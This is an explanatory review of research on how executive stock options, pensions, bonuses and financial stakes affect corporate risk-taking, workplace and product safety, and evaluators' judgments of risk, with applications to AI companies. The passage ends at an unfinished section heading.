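Until 2005, American companies could grant options at the current share price without deducting any cost from their reported profits. An accounting rule called FAS 123R then made them deduct the options' estimated value. The rule changed how companies accounted for options but not how risky their businesses were, so several groups of economists have used it to test how options affect executives' risk-taking.

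Technology companies fought the rule hardest. The body that sets American accounting standards received 6,536 letters about it, about 2,300 of them from Cisco Systems and its employees.

*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) estimates that companies cut options' share of chief executives' pay by about 17 percentage points. The companies facing the largest accounting charges cut the most. Companies with high research spending or strong growth prospects, which in theory had most to gain from a chief executive willing to take risks, made much the same cuts as the others. This suggests that many boards had granted options because they looked free rather than to encourage risk-taking.

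Hayes and colleagues found little sign of a matching fall in risk, either in share volatility or in companies' investment and borrowing. That seems to contradict Shue and Townsend, but the experiment has a serious flaw because boards gave out more restricted stock, bonuses and long-term awards as they cut options. Many of the new share awards would vest only if the company met a target. Such an award pays nothing below the target and increasing amounts above it, so it rewards large swings much as an option does. For some chief executives, these awards may have replaced the incentive to take risks that options had provided.

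Companies also had years of warning, and by 2002 more than a hundred had voluntarily started deducting the cost of options. The rule applied to every listed company at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang (2023), in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, re-examined the same rule and found a large fall in risk. They compared 1,327 companies over the six years before 2005 and the six years after it, separating those that had relied heavily on options from those that had not. They also measured risk differently, treating each company as a bundle of business lines and calculating how volatile the bundle would be if each line behaved like the shares of companies operating only in that line.

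By this measure, risk at the option-heavy companies fell by 8.3 percentage points compared with the others, about a fifth of its earlier average of 41%. These companies closed riskier lines of business and opened safer ones, but their spending on acquisitions, research and equipment did not change significantly. The safer lines had poorer growth prospects, so Carline and colleagues conclude that the chief executives' caution cost shareholders money.

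The fall is suspiciously large for such a small change in pay. Before the rule, an extra percentage point of volatility added about $167,000 to the value of the average chief executive's options at an option-heavy company, compared with about $138,000 afterwards. After subtracting the change at other companies, the drop was only $19,000, which seems a weak reason to reorganise a large business.

The measure of risk may explain part of the puzzle. A company's measured risk falls when share prices across its industry become less volatile, even if its managers do nothing. The years from 1999 to 2004 included the dot-com boom and crash, and technology companies were heavy users of options. The main comparison adjusts for lasting differences between industries and for market-wide turbulence in particular years, but neither adjustment removes a fall in volatility concentrated in technology.

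Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2015), in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, avoided much of this difficulty by studying one decision in one industry. Oil and gas producers can hedge by agreeing a price in advance for what they will sell later. This protects them if prices fall, but they give up the gain if prices rise. Producers that had to cut their option pay after the rule increased the share of output they hedged from about 23% to 50%, relative to producers that had granted no options or had already been deducting the cost of options. Their cash flow also became much steadier.

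The sample is small and covers only 2003 to 2006. The result is still more persuasive than the fall in Carline and colleagues' measure, because a producer can change its hedging quickly, while moving into a new business takes years. Any effect of pay on risk should therefore appear first in decisions like hedging.

### A danger nobody expected

Gormley and colleagues also studied changes in risk rather than pay, comparing what chief executives with different holdings did when their companies suddenly became riskier to own.

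They identified 143 companies in industries where workers had handled a newly listed carcinogen, and compared them with 341 companies that had no such exposure. The new listings came in five different years between 1985 and 2004. The typical potential liability was around 5% of a company's assets, and a loss of that size would make the median exposed company 30 times as likely to fall into financial distress.

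The variance of the exposed companies' shares (the square of their volatility) rose by about 60%. The rise was about 50% larger at companies whose chief executive had a vega one standard deviation above average. To protect the company, chief executives with low vegas built up more cash, cut research spending by more and bought more businesses in unrelated industries. A one-standard-deviation increase in vega made such a purchase 2.5 percentage points less likely each year.

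Delta had the opposite effect on borrowing and cash. Chief executives who stood to lose more from a fall in the share price cut debt more and saved more cash. This fits the theory that options reward their holders for swings in the share price but also expose them to those swings.

Hidden differences between people could still explain some of the findings, since someone who likes risk may both choose a job with many options and react calmly to bad news. Gormley and colleagues controlled for the chief executives' age and time in the job and for the companies' finances, and the results held. They lacked exposure data for individual companies and inferred it from industry records, so some of the 143 companies may never have used the chemical.

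Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the position of an AI company that learns its model is dangerous. But the protective steps in the study, holding cash and owning an unrelated subsidiary, help a company survive lawsuits from workers with cancer and do nothing to prevent the cancer. The study does not show whether the same chief executives also made their factories safer.

### Why the results differ

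The studies tested different changes in pay and measured different kinds of risk.

| Study | What changed | Measure of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shue and Townsend | Option grants grew on schedule | Share volatility | Up 2.8–4.2% for 10% more options |
| Hayes and colleagues | Shares and bonuses replaced options | Share volatility, investment, borrowing | Little change |
| Carline and colleagues | The same | Mix of business lines | Down by about a fifth |
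| Bakke and colleagues | The same, in oil and gas | Share of output hedged | Up from 23% to 50% |
| Gormley and colleagues | Danger rose while holdings stayed much the same | Share variance | Rose half as much again with a high vega |

Hayes and colleagues, unlike the others, found no clear effect. Their result is probably the easiest to discount, because boards replaced many options with awards that worked like options. Another possible explanation is that chief executives at most companies cannot change volatility much in a year or two. The companies with clear effects could change their risk quickly, for example by hedging or borrowing.

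The effect of an option also depends on what the executive already owns. Shue and Townsend found that new options had three to five times as much effect on volatility when they were large relative to the chief executive's existing options. An executive who already holds many options has a high delta, and so loses a lot if the share price falls.

Research spending follows a similar curve. According to Billings, companies spend more on research and get more profits and patents from it as options' vega rises from low to moderate levels, but further increases in vega bring diminishing returns. Researchers could therefore find a strong effect among companies with low vega and none among those with high vega.

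The evidence supports an effect of options on financial risk, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Shue and Townsend's estimate, the most careful one, shows a modest effect for an ordinary pay rise, and nearly half of that effect comes from debt.

### Pensions and other deferred pay

There is less evidence on pensions, partly because American companies did not have to publish full details of their executives' pensions until 2007. *Pay Me Later* (Sundaram and Yermack, 2007) was the first large study, covering the chief executives of 237 big companies. The annual increase in the value of a chief executive's pension was about 10% of total pay, and about 13% for those aged 61 to 65. Economists call these pensions inside debt because the company owes the money to its own managers.

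Chief executives with a lot of inside debt (pensions and deferred pay) compared with their equity ran their companies more conservatively and kept the risk of default lower. The pensions may not be the cause, however, because they also grow with age. A 64-year-old may avoid a risky expansion because of a large pension, or because they have no time left to see it through. Boards of stable old companies, like the water utility in the example, are also more likely to offer pensions.

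Wei and Yermack published a better test in 2011, using the disclosure rules of 2007. Early in 2007, investors learned how much companies owed their chief executives, and this news was unrelated to any new product or strategy. Where the sums were large, the companies' bonds rose in price, their shares fell, and both became less volatile. Investors evidently expected these chief executives to avoid risk, which would make the companies more likely to repay lenders but deny shareholders some of the gains from taking risks.

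The shareholders lost more than the lenders gained, so the companies as a whole became less valuable. Using pensions to make executives more cautious may therefore have a financial cost. But the study measures what investors believed during a few weeks of 2007, and they may have been wrong about how the chief executives would behave.

Gonzalez, Hagendorff and Voulgaris (2018) used a stronger design to study companies that still owed pensions to retired chief executives. The more a company owed, the less the successor's pay encouraged risk-taking. Retired chief executives who were owed more were also more likely to stay on the board, where they could influence the successor's pay. To test whether the pensions caused the difference in pay, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a source of differences in pensions that should affect the successor's pay only through the pension itself.

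Only the part of the pension with no separate fund or security behind it had this effect, which supports the theory that a pension encourages caution only if the company's failure would destroy it. However, the finding shows only that retired executives influenced their successors' pay, not that the successors then took less risk.

All this caution benefits lenders. If a product would injure thousands of people but cost the company only a tenth of its value in damages, a manager with a large pension would have little financial reason to stop it, because the company would survive and pay the pension in full.

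### The dispute over 2008

Many people blamed the 2008 banking crisis on bankers' pay. They thought bankers had taken reckless risks because they kept their bonuses from good years and lost little in bad ones.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied nearly a hundred large American banks. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake in the share price did no better during the credit crisis than other banks, and by some measures they did worse. They should have done better if weak incentives had caused the losses. Banks that had paid more in options or cash bonuses did no worse than others.

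The chief executives also did not sell their shares before the crash. They lost at least $30 million each on average, though a few very large losses raised that figure, and the median loss was a little over $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that people who knew their banks were heading for disaster would have sold. If they are right, the chief executives misjudged mortgages, and better pay contracts would not have corrected the mistake.

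In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers finished well ahead over 2000 to 2008, contrary to the view that they were ruined along with their banks. Together, the five at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the five at Lehman about $1 billion. Those sums were larger than the value of the shares they had owned at the start of the period, so they came out ahead even though their remaining shares became almost worthless.

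The two sets of figures are compatible because Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted executives' losses, while Bebchuk and colleagues counted their overall profits. Suppose an executive starts with shares worth 50, receives more every year, sells 100 worth before the bank fails and still owns 150 worth when it does. The executive loses 150 in the failure but has still made a profit of 50, because the sales brought in 100 and the original shares were worth 50.

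Executives' incentives depend on what they could expect when they made a decision. In 2004, bankers who bought risky mortgages could expect several years of bonuses and share sales before any losses appeared. By 2007, they had little more to collect and could lose a great deal. Their large losses at the end therefore don't prove that they had good reason to be careful at the start. Bebchuk and colleagues did not claim to have shown that bankers gambled knowingly, and large profits don't prove it.

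Fahlenbrach and Stulz's main result may also mean that banks did badly because their chief executives' interests were well aligned with those of shareholders. Heavy debt gives a bank's shareholders a reason to gamble, and a chief executive with a large shareholding would have the same reason.

In *Yesterday's Heroes*, Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) questioned whether pay had caused the risk. They confirmed that risky financial companies paid their executives more than safer companies of similar size. But an executive who has to hold shares in a volatile company bears more risk and will ask for more money in return. The researchers measured each company's riskiness from its share price years before it set the pay, and found that this earlier risk predicted the higher pay. Large institutional investors, which have the most power to influence pay, were also more likely to own shares in these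 companies, so the executives had probably not simply awarded themselves the extra pay.

This is strong evidence that risk affects pay, but it does not rule out that pay also affects risk. A bank that was already risky in the 1990s may have been risky partly because of how it paid people then.

Whether pay made bankers reckless is still disputed. It is much clearer that owning a fortune in their own banks' shares did not make them careful enough to save the banks. If Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right that the chief executives misjudged the danger, a financial stake cannot protect a company from a risk its leaders do not see.

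### What carries over to AI companies

The findings about borrowing apply least to AI companies. A chief executive can make shares more volatile by taking on debt, but that has no direct bearing on whether a model is safe to release. The banking evidence also comes from companies that financed most of their assets with borrowed money. An AI company that raises its money by selling shares puts less of lenders' money at risk. However, people outside the company can be exposed to losses as lenders are, because they would bear any harm from a release that the company could not afford to pay for.

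Conclusions about shareholder value also need care. Carline and colleagues call caution costly from the viewpoint of an investor with small stakes in many companies, for whom one bankruptcy hardly matters. But that investor can't diversify away the risk of an AI disaster that damages the whole economy, and would welcome some caution about it. The diversified investor's viewpoint doesn't fit Anthropic's founders either, since nearly all their wealth is in one company.

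The difference between old and new options probably does apply to AI companies. Most options at Anthropic behave like shares, with a high delta and relatively little vega. In the carcinogen study, chief executives with high deltas did more to protect their companies' finances when danger appeared. Recent hires differ because they have few old options, and Shue and Townsend found that new options had the most effect on such holders. Their estimates were also about twice as large in technology and finance as in other industries, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

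A company can change a release date immediately, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. In this respect, release dates are more like hedging than like a factory or a research programme, which take longer to change. If pay influences AI executives, it may therefore affect the timing of releases before it affects what the company builds, though no study has tested this.

The argument over Bear Stearns and Lehman applies most strongly to people who have already sold a lot, such as the OpenAI staff who each sold $30 million of shares in 2025. They could lose the full value of their remaining shares and still be rich. Dario and Daniela Amodei kept nearly all their shares in Anthropic's offering, so they more closely resemble the bank chief executives who kept their shares and lost heavily.

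Companies may need years to change these incentives. After the carcinogen listings, boards immediately reduced the vega of new awards, but three years later awards from before the listing still made up almost half of the average chief executive's vega. Total vega took six years to fall clearly. If an AI company changed how it pays its leaders today, they would still hold their existing shares and options, and would be thinking about those at the next few releases.

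The studies are least informative about risk evaluators, because their subjects are chief executives, who can borrow, hedge or buy another company when their pay changes. Evaluators, who can't make these decisions, affect the company's risk mainly through what they put in a test report and how firmly they defend it.

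## Does executive pay affect product, workplace and plant safety?

Volatility in a company's share price does not reliably show whether the company is injuring people, so some researchers have counted product recalls, workplace injuries and reactor faults instead. They find that companies that pay their chief executives heavily in options have somewhat more recalls and safety violations. But American nuclear reactors do not seem to have become more dangerous after profit-seeking companies bought them, probably because a reactor earns nothing while a fault keeps it shut.

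### Product recalls

In *Throwing caution to the wind* (2015), Wowak, Mannor and Wowak compared chief executives' pay with product recalls. According to Public Citizen, they studied companies with at least $10 million in sales and assets in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. For each company, they calculated the average share of the chief executive's pay that came from stock options over two years, then counted recalls in the following year.

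An increase in options from 25% to 75% of executive pay was associated with a 35% higher probability of a product recall, according to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If the 35% is a proportional increase, a company with a 10% chance of a recall would instead have a 13.5% chance.

Wowak and colleagues found that the link between stock options and product recalls was weaker among founders and long-serving chief executives. This fits Shue and Townsend's finding that new options had less effect on executives who already held many. The recall study therefore probably applies more to a recently hired executive at an AI company than to Anthropic's founders.

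The study doesn't establish that options cause recalls. The recalls can't have changed the pay, which came first, but a company launching many new products might both grant more options and have more recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that recalls a faulty product immediately may protect its customers better than one that keeps quiet about the fault.

### Injuries at work

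*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) has better evidence of cause. The study followed 1,916 listed American companies from 2000 to 2018 and counted the penalties that federal agencies imposed for breaking health and safety rules and other labour laws. When a chief executive's vega (how much they gain when the share price becomes more volatile) was one standard deviation higher, the company had 6.7% more violations.

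Violations also fell after the 2005 accounting rule led companies to cut option pay. This makes it more likely that options had been causing some of the violations, though boards replaced many of the options with awards that worked in much the same way.

The effect is small. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so a 6.7% increase means about one extra violation per company every 37 years. Penalties averaged only $148,000 a year, which gives a large company little financial reason to prevent violations, and companies with more violations were more profitable.

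Chircop and colleagues found that companies with high-vega chief executives cut safety-related spending and gave employees more work. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, had earlier found the same changes at companies under pressure to meet profit forecasts. Even a small miss can sharply lower a company's share price, as when eBay's shares fell 22% after its quarterly profit came in one cent a share below analysts' forecasts (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017).

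Caskey and Ozel matched profit forecasts with injury records from individual shops and factories. Their sample contained 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to Metroforensics (2017). OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured or became ill at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others.

The comparison group included both companies that missed the forecast and companies that beat it comfortably. Injuries were highest at the companies in between, which suggests that managers took risks with safety to reach the target. If the cause were financial trouble, injuries should have been highest at the companies that missed, and if it were busy factories, at those that beat the forecast comfortably. Anthropic, as a newly listed company, now faces the same kind of quarterly forecasts.

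Ordinary employees' stock options seem to have the opposite effect on safety from chief executives' options. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* links them to lower injury rates and attributes this to experienced staff staying longer and colleagues cooperating more. The study rules out the possibility that employees with options simply report fewer safety problems.

This is encouraging for companies that give equity to everyone, but it may not apply to AI companies. Factory workers with options are protecting themselves and their coworkers, while staff at an AI company would mostly be protecting strangers.

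Shares may also affect safety differently from options. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a conference paper, finds fewer injuries where managers lose more from a fall in the share price, and more injuries where they gain more from volatility. That fits the theory, and most of Anthropic's options behave like shares.

### Companies with only one drug

An executive may also push a doubtful product because the company has no others. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) studied this problem in 235 cancer drugs that listed companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002.

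Drugs go through three phases of trials. Phase I is a small test of safety, Phase II tests the drug's effectiveness in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III can involve thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein compared established companies with small ones, which had revenue of no more than $30 million and usually only one or two drugs in development.

| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Reached Phase II within two years | Of those, reached Phase III within three years |
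|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
| Small, with little cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Small, with plenty of cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

The small companies moved more drugs into Phase II, but tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients in those trials, compared with 12% at established companies. At the small companies with plenty of cash, the figure was 4%.

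Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple model. Suppose a Phase II trial costs I, success would be worth X and happens with probability p, and the company could get A by giving up and selling what it has. Shareholders should want to continue if:

pX − I ≥ A

A manager who would personally lose something worth b by giving up will continue if:

pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose a successful drug is worth 100, the trial costs 20, and going ahead means giving up another 10. Shareholders should then want at least a 30% chance of success, but a manager who personally gains 15 from going ahead, whether or not the drug works, would accept 15%. A company short of cash has to persuade outside investors to pay for the trial, and they will refuse if the drug looks weak. Managers whose company has enough cash can run the trial without asking investors for money.

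The small companies do not seem to have been making sensible bets on drugs with a larger payoff. Adjusting for the drugs' novelty and market size barely changed the results, and the few of their drugs that reached the market sold less than established companies' drugs. They may instead have started with worse compounds. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a later study of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that companies choose what to test for commercial as well as scientific reasons, which makes them hard to compare. Worse compounds alone would not easily explain why the companies with more cash did so much worse than those with less, though these groups are small.

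The study measured weak drugs rather than injuries, and it doesn't show that equity was the problem. The manager's personal loss from stopping, b, could reflect losing a job, losing the value of skills that are useful only on this project, or being too optimistic about the drug. Shareholders would have done better if the manager had stopped, so a larger shareholding might have made the manager more willing to stop.

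Anthropic and OpenAI also depend heavily on one kind of product and have raised a lot of money. But they have older models on sale and new ones in development, so cancelling one model would not normally threaten either company. They would be more like the one-drug companies if they found a danger that every later model was likely to share.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

American utilities used to run nuclear reactors under price regulation that let them recover their costs from customers. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

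Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that nuclear reactors became less safe after they were sold. She compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change at reactors that were not sold, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if faults fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, she would attribute a reduction of two faults to the sale, because the other two would probably have disappeared anyway.

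The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power. Their workers also received less radiation. According to earlier research that *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes, the reactors produced about 10% more electricity than they would have under their old owners, and the extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year.

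Hausman suggests that the owners took care because outages were expensive. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so most of its daily revenue is profit. The extra electricity from the sold reactors brought in about six cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1.5 million in sales each day it is idle. Better maintenance prevents both accidents and outages, so even an owner who cares only about money has a reason to pay for it. Under the old system, a utility lost less from an outage because its prices depended on its costs.

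The evidence that safety improved is weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined emergency shutdowns after correcting several problems with the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Lei and Tsai's results still don't support the original fear that safety would get worse, but serious faults are so rare that researchers could miss a modest decline.

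The profit motive's effect on reactors has varied by country. Benson found that reliability improved greatly after similar reforms in the United States and Canada, but only modestly or not at all elsewhere.

Hausman also points out that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she assumes that reactors with fewer small faults are less likely to have one. This is reasonable, but an emergency shutdown costs the owner money immediately, while a hidden weakness that doesn't interrupt production may cost nothing for years. Limited liability also leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Her explanation requires a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and it may fail at a plant that is about to close anyway, since the owner has few future profits to protect.

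### Would an unsafe AI model stop earning money?

Some unsafe models would reduce their developer's revenue, much as a faulty reactor reduces its owner's. If a model deletes customers' files or gives them bad advice, the customers will notice and may switch to a competitor. A company that sells to banks and hospitals has a strong financial reason to fix such errors.

Other dangers would not interrupt sales. A model that can break into computer systems can still help customers with programming, and it may sell better because the same ability makes it good at finding bugs. The people harmed by a break-in may not have subscriptions to cancel.

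A nuclear regulator can also force an owner to stop operating a plant, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If executives at another company overruled their researchers' objections, the model could keep earning money until customers left or a government intervened.

Withdrawing a model may cost less than closing a reactor because many customers can return to an older version. This makes it easier for a company to act once it has found a problem, but the prospect of a withdrawal also gives it less reason to look for problems before launch.

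### Transocean's safety bonuses

If safety doesn't increase revenue, a company can try to reward it through bonuses, but this can work badly, as it did at Transocean. The company owned the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. Transocean later told shareholders that, by certain statistical measures, 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history" (Barr, 2011, *Bonuses come first at Transocean*).

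The executives received safety bonuses for that year. The chief executive, Steve Newman, got a total bonus of $374,062 in a package worth $5.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011).

Transocean (2011) explained the calculation in a letter to the US stock market regulator. Cash flow counted for half of the target bonus and safety for a quarter. Half of the safety score came from the number of deaths, illnesses and injuries needing more than minor first aid for every 200,000 hours worked. This was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73. The other half came from a severity rate, which scored each incident from 1 point, if it might need minor first aid, to 30, if it might kill someone. This was 35.4, better than the target of 38.0. Under the formula, the executives earned 115% of their target for safety.

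Even a disaster makes little difference to such rates at a large company. Nine of Transocean's own employees died on the rig. At a company whose 20,000 employees work 40 million hours a year, nine deaths would add 0.045 to the injury rate, the same as nine cuts that need stitches. They would add at most 1.35 to the severity rate, even if the company scored each death separately, and neither rate includes spilled oil.

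On Newman's recommendation, the board's pay committee departed from the formula and cut the injury-rate part to zero because of the deaths, which left the executives with 67.4% of their target for safety. By these figures, about $140,000 of Newman's bonus was for safety. The year before, the committee had paid no bonuses at all after fatal accidents in four regions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that, after public criticism, the executives agreed to give away their 2010 safety bonuses.

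Equity penalized the executives more reliably than the safety formula did. Their February 2010 options had an exercise price of $83.32, but by October the shares were trading at around $64. The board then partly offset the loss for three executives by giving them new stock awards worth $600,000 to $800,000 each, to keep them from leaving.

Safety bonuses may still work for common accidents. In the conference paper on workplace injuries, companies that tied managers' pay to safety recorded fewer injuries, though the bonuses also give managers a reason to underreport them. An AI company that rewarded executives for reducing harmful answers might get fewer of them, but the bonus would give executives little reason to prevent a rare catastrophe.

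### When profit and safety point the same way

A profit-seeking owner has good reason to prevent accidents that are frequent enough to measure, traceable to the company and costly to the owner. An emergency reactor shutdown meets all three conditions. The owner sees it at once, knows which plant failed and loses money until it restarts.

Caskey and Ozel's study supports the condition about cost. The link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs by more, and at companies with large government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. It was also weaker in highly unionised industries, where unions negotiate and help enforce safety rules. Outside attention may help too, since *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies followed by more financial analysts.

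An AI model's everyday errors often meet the three conditions, at least when they hurt paying customers, but a catastrophe would probably meet none of them. Companies have no record of past catastrophes to measure the risk from, investigators might not be able to prove which model an attacker had used, and the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

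## Does a financial stake change what people believe about a risk?

Suppose a model's tests point to a 10% chance of a serious failure. One evaluator believes that figure but reports 2%. Another reports 10% and recommends the release anyway. A third sincerely concludes from the same tests that the chance is 2%. A financial stake could lead to any of these, and all of them make a risky release more likely.

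Each problem needs a different remedy. Penalties for false reports and legal protection for people who speak up would help with an evaluator who hides the danger. If the evaluator sees the danger and accepts it, their financial interest has to change. Neither remedy does much about a sincere mistake, because someone who believes the risk is 2% isn't hiding anything and doesn't expect to be punished. In that case the company needs a second opinion from someone without the bias.

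Experiments show fairly clearly that taking a side changes what people believe, even when they could earn money by being accurate, but it is much less clear that owning shares has the same effect.

### Taking a side

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which they and their colleagues had students negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Each student took one side, read the same case documents and guessed what a judge would award, with a small bonus for an accurate guess. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more on average than students playing the driver.

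In one version, some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the documents, and others learned afterwards. Among the pairs who knew while reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who found out later. Both groups had the same interests by the time they negotiated, so the difference must come from how they had read the evidence. When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the bias shrank and failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

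Risk evaluators are in the same position as the students who knew their side while reading, because they know whose model they are testing before they see any results.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can drop a bias when their job changes from arguing a case to judging it. They had 112 people negotiate the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million value that eight professors had set.

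The sellers' advisers privately put the company's value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The experiment also varied the advisers' pay. Some got a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some relied on their client for future business. The type of pay did not significantly affect their private estimates. Advisers on the fixed fee were biased even though they gained nothing from a better price for their client. If the same is true of risk evaluators, paying them in cash instead of shares would leave much of their bias in place as long as they still worked for the company.

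However, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money. It had only 56 advisers, or about nine for each combination of side and pay. The sums were also tiny. An adviser whose pay depended on the price gained 50 cents for each $1 million of improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone with $10 million of stock.

Professionals showed a smaller bias in the same direction. Moore and his coauthors gave five difficult accounting cases to auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had reason to be on guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. *Conflicts of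 Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, an earlier article by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), calls this process "moral seduction" because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Colleagues may be able to counteract this bias. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, managers could talk people playing auditors into a biased view, but the bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to a group that pressed its members to follow its goals. A safety team with strong standards might protect its members in this way, though a team that mostly wanted the launch to go well would presumably strengthen the bias.

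### What mortgage managers did with their own money

People rarely say what they privately believe about a danger in their own industry, but their personal spending may show it. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) applied this idea to the American housing boom of the 2000s. They studied 400 people from the guest list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages and selling them to investors. Most were mid-level managers who priced or traded these bundles. If they knew a crash was coming, they should at least have avoided buying more property for themselves.

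In 2005, the mortgage managers made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 8 for lawyers outside property law. The gap with the lawyers could be due to chance. The mortgage managers also did not sell homes faster than the analysts before the crash. From 2000 to 2010, their property portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts', after adjusting for age.

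Bonuses don't seem to explain this. The managers' incomes rose in the boom, but so did the analysts', and the managers' purchases were no more cautious relative to their income. They also sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom soon afterwards, which suggests they had expected the good years to last.

The results make it hard to believe that mortgage managers as a group saw the crash coming and kept quiet. They fit Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding that bank chief executives held on to their shares until the crash. Homes are a better test than shares, because executives may keep their company's shares out of loyalty. But some people knew about particular problems. Lawsuits later turned up emails in which staff who created mortgage securities called them garbage. Someone could think that about a bundle of risky loans and still expect house prices in their own suburb to rise.

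Cheng and colleagues say they can't tell why the managers were so optimistic. The job may have persuaded them, or optimists may have gone into mortgages. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did about 6 percentage points worse on their own property trades than managers at firms that bought the securities, which fits the idea that people believe what they are selling. But the study didn't measure how much any of the managers stood to gain from the boom, so it can't show whether a larger stake goes with a stronger belief.

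Nobody could run quite the same test on AI staff. A person who expects house prices to fall can protect their money by renting, but no purchase protects against a catastrophe that kills everybody. So an AI company employee who buys a house and saves for retirement may only be planning for the case where things go well.

### Drug trials and their authors' shares

The evidence from medicine is more direct, because drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that the product worked,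 about 64% of company-funded ones would. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show whether the two groups differed.

By the usual standards, the company-funded studies were as good as the others at randomly assigning patients to treatments, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The bias could enter through choices that the usual checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Another, innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

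Evaluators of AI models have similar discretion. They decide which dangerous abilities to look for and how hard to try to bring them out. If they stop early, they can get a reassuring result without misreporting anything.

Cochrane's review covers who paid for the research, not what the researchers owned. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined share ownership in 509 trials from three leading medical journals. When at least one author held shares in the company funding the trial, 75% of trials favoured the treatment, compared with about 40% when none did. After adjustment for funding, employment and other ties, share ownership was the only tie still linked to a favourable result. The adjusted figures are equivalent to a rise in favourable results from 40% to about 70%, with an uncertainty range of just over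 50% to 84%.

This is the most direct evidence here on the question about equity, but it is only a correlation. Nearly all the trials with shareholding authors were company-funded, and many of their authors worked for the company, so it is hard to separate the effect of the shares from that of the funding or the job. Large drug companies that give staff shares may also be better at picking drugs. An earlier study of heart trials found no link between authors' shares and results. Even if shares do bias trials, the bias could come from sincere belief or deliberate choice.

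### When advisers disclose the conflict

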